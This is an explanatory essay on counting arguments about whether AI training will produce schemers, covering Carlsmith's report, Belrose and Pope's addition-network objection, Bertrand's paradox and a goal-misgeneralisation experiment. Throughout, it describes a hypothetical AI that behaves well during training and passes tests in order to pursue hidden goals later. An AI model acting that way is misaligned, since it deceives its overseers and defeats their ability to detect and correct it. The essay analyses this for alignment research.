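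Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies a counting argument to the narrower question of whether training will produce a schemer. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer could have almost any goal and still see that behaving well would help it. More kinds of schemer would therefore score well, so other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer and we should therefore take the possibility seriously.

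### Belrose and Pope's objection

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. Training on 992 correct examples rules out all but about 10^430,096,561 of them. Almost all the remaining assignments give wrong answers to nearly every new problem, so counting alone would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and learn nothing else, when in fact it learns to add.

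The network can reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks did no better than chance on new cases, although their parameters were often close to those of networks that had learned properly. Ordinary training passed many bad solutions and ended at a solution that was right 98.5% of the time. Networks tend to learn simple functions, so training one is very different from drawing a function at random.

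Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when we don't know which one will occur. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applies to AI a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand that shows why this can fail. The puzzle starts with an equal-sided triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. We then choose a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord.

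| How we choose the chord | Chance that it is longer than a side |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

In Bertrand's paradox, three methods of choosing a random chord of a circle give different probabilities that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle, even though all three choose from the same chords. The same problem arises in estimating how likely a mind is to have a given goal. Choosing uniformly among programs, network parameters or descriptions of goals would give three different answers, and training doesn't choose uniformly among any of them.

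In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to the creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found any working proteins because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work. The comparison is harsh, but both arguments mistakenly treat the process, whether evolution or training, as a random draw from the whole space.

### Replies to the objection

Some people who responded to Belrose and Pope agreed that a uniform count is wrong but thought a better count would save the argument. Many more networks compute a simple function than a complicated one, so counting networks instead of functions correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. On this view, a weighted count can still put most of the probability on minds with goals people wouldn't want.

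That may be true, but the argument then depends on the weights rather than on the size of the space. To know whether human-friendly goals get a large or small weight, we have to study how training forms goals.

A better reply is that engineers can use new examples to identify a network that has only memorised its training set, and then change it, but a capable schemer would answer those examples correctly for the same reason that it behaved well in training. Success at addition therefore gives us less reassurance about goals than Belrose and Pope suggest. They also put the chance that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a counting argument removes a reason to expect schemers, but such a low figure needs evidence that training disfavours them. They offer some indirect evidence, such as networks' preference for functions whose output changes little when the input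 changes slightly.

Carlsmith replied that a count can still be a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else. If Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, we'd guess that he had Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. We still know little about what he eats. In the same way, we may learn little about networks' goals from their success at generalising. But learning that Bob loves Mexican food would matter more than the number of restaurants, and Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favours would similarly outweigh the count.

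In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that the choice of distribution hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any distribution not designed to favour them. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave a biological example. Most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would presumably produce a legless blob of brain tissue. Yet nearly all known clever land animals have legs, because selection favoured them.

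### What the probability depends on

A small calculation shows how little the size of the space settles. Suppose there are N possible goals, k of them are acceptable, and training is w times as likely to produce any given acceptable goal as any given unacceptable one. The chance of an acceptable result is:

P = kw / (kw + N − k)

If ten of a million possible goals are acceptable and training favours none of them (w = 1), the chance of getting an acceptable goal is one in 100,000. If training favours each acceptable goal by a factor of a million, the chance is 91%. Adding a trillion goals that training never produces would change neither probability. A small space can also be dangerous. With only two possible goals, a training method that produces the bad one 99% of the time is worse than a method that reliably produces an acceptable one from a vast space.

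In a large space, training has to supply enough information to single out the right region, but this needn't be much. About 332 yes-or-no choices narrow a space by a factor of 10^100, and training data for language models contains trillions of words and word fragments, many of them about what people want. Training may still not use that information to form the right goals. Gradient training fails to find long parity functions, for example, even though they are easy to specify.

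We can learn more from cases where researchers changed the training. In a 2023 experiment on goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. This changed the training examples but not the goals the network could represent.
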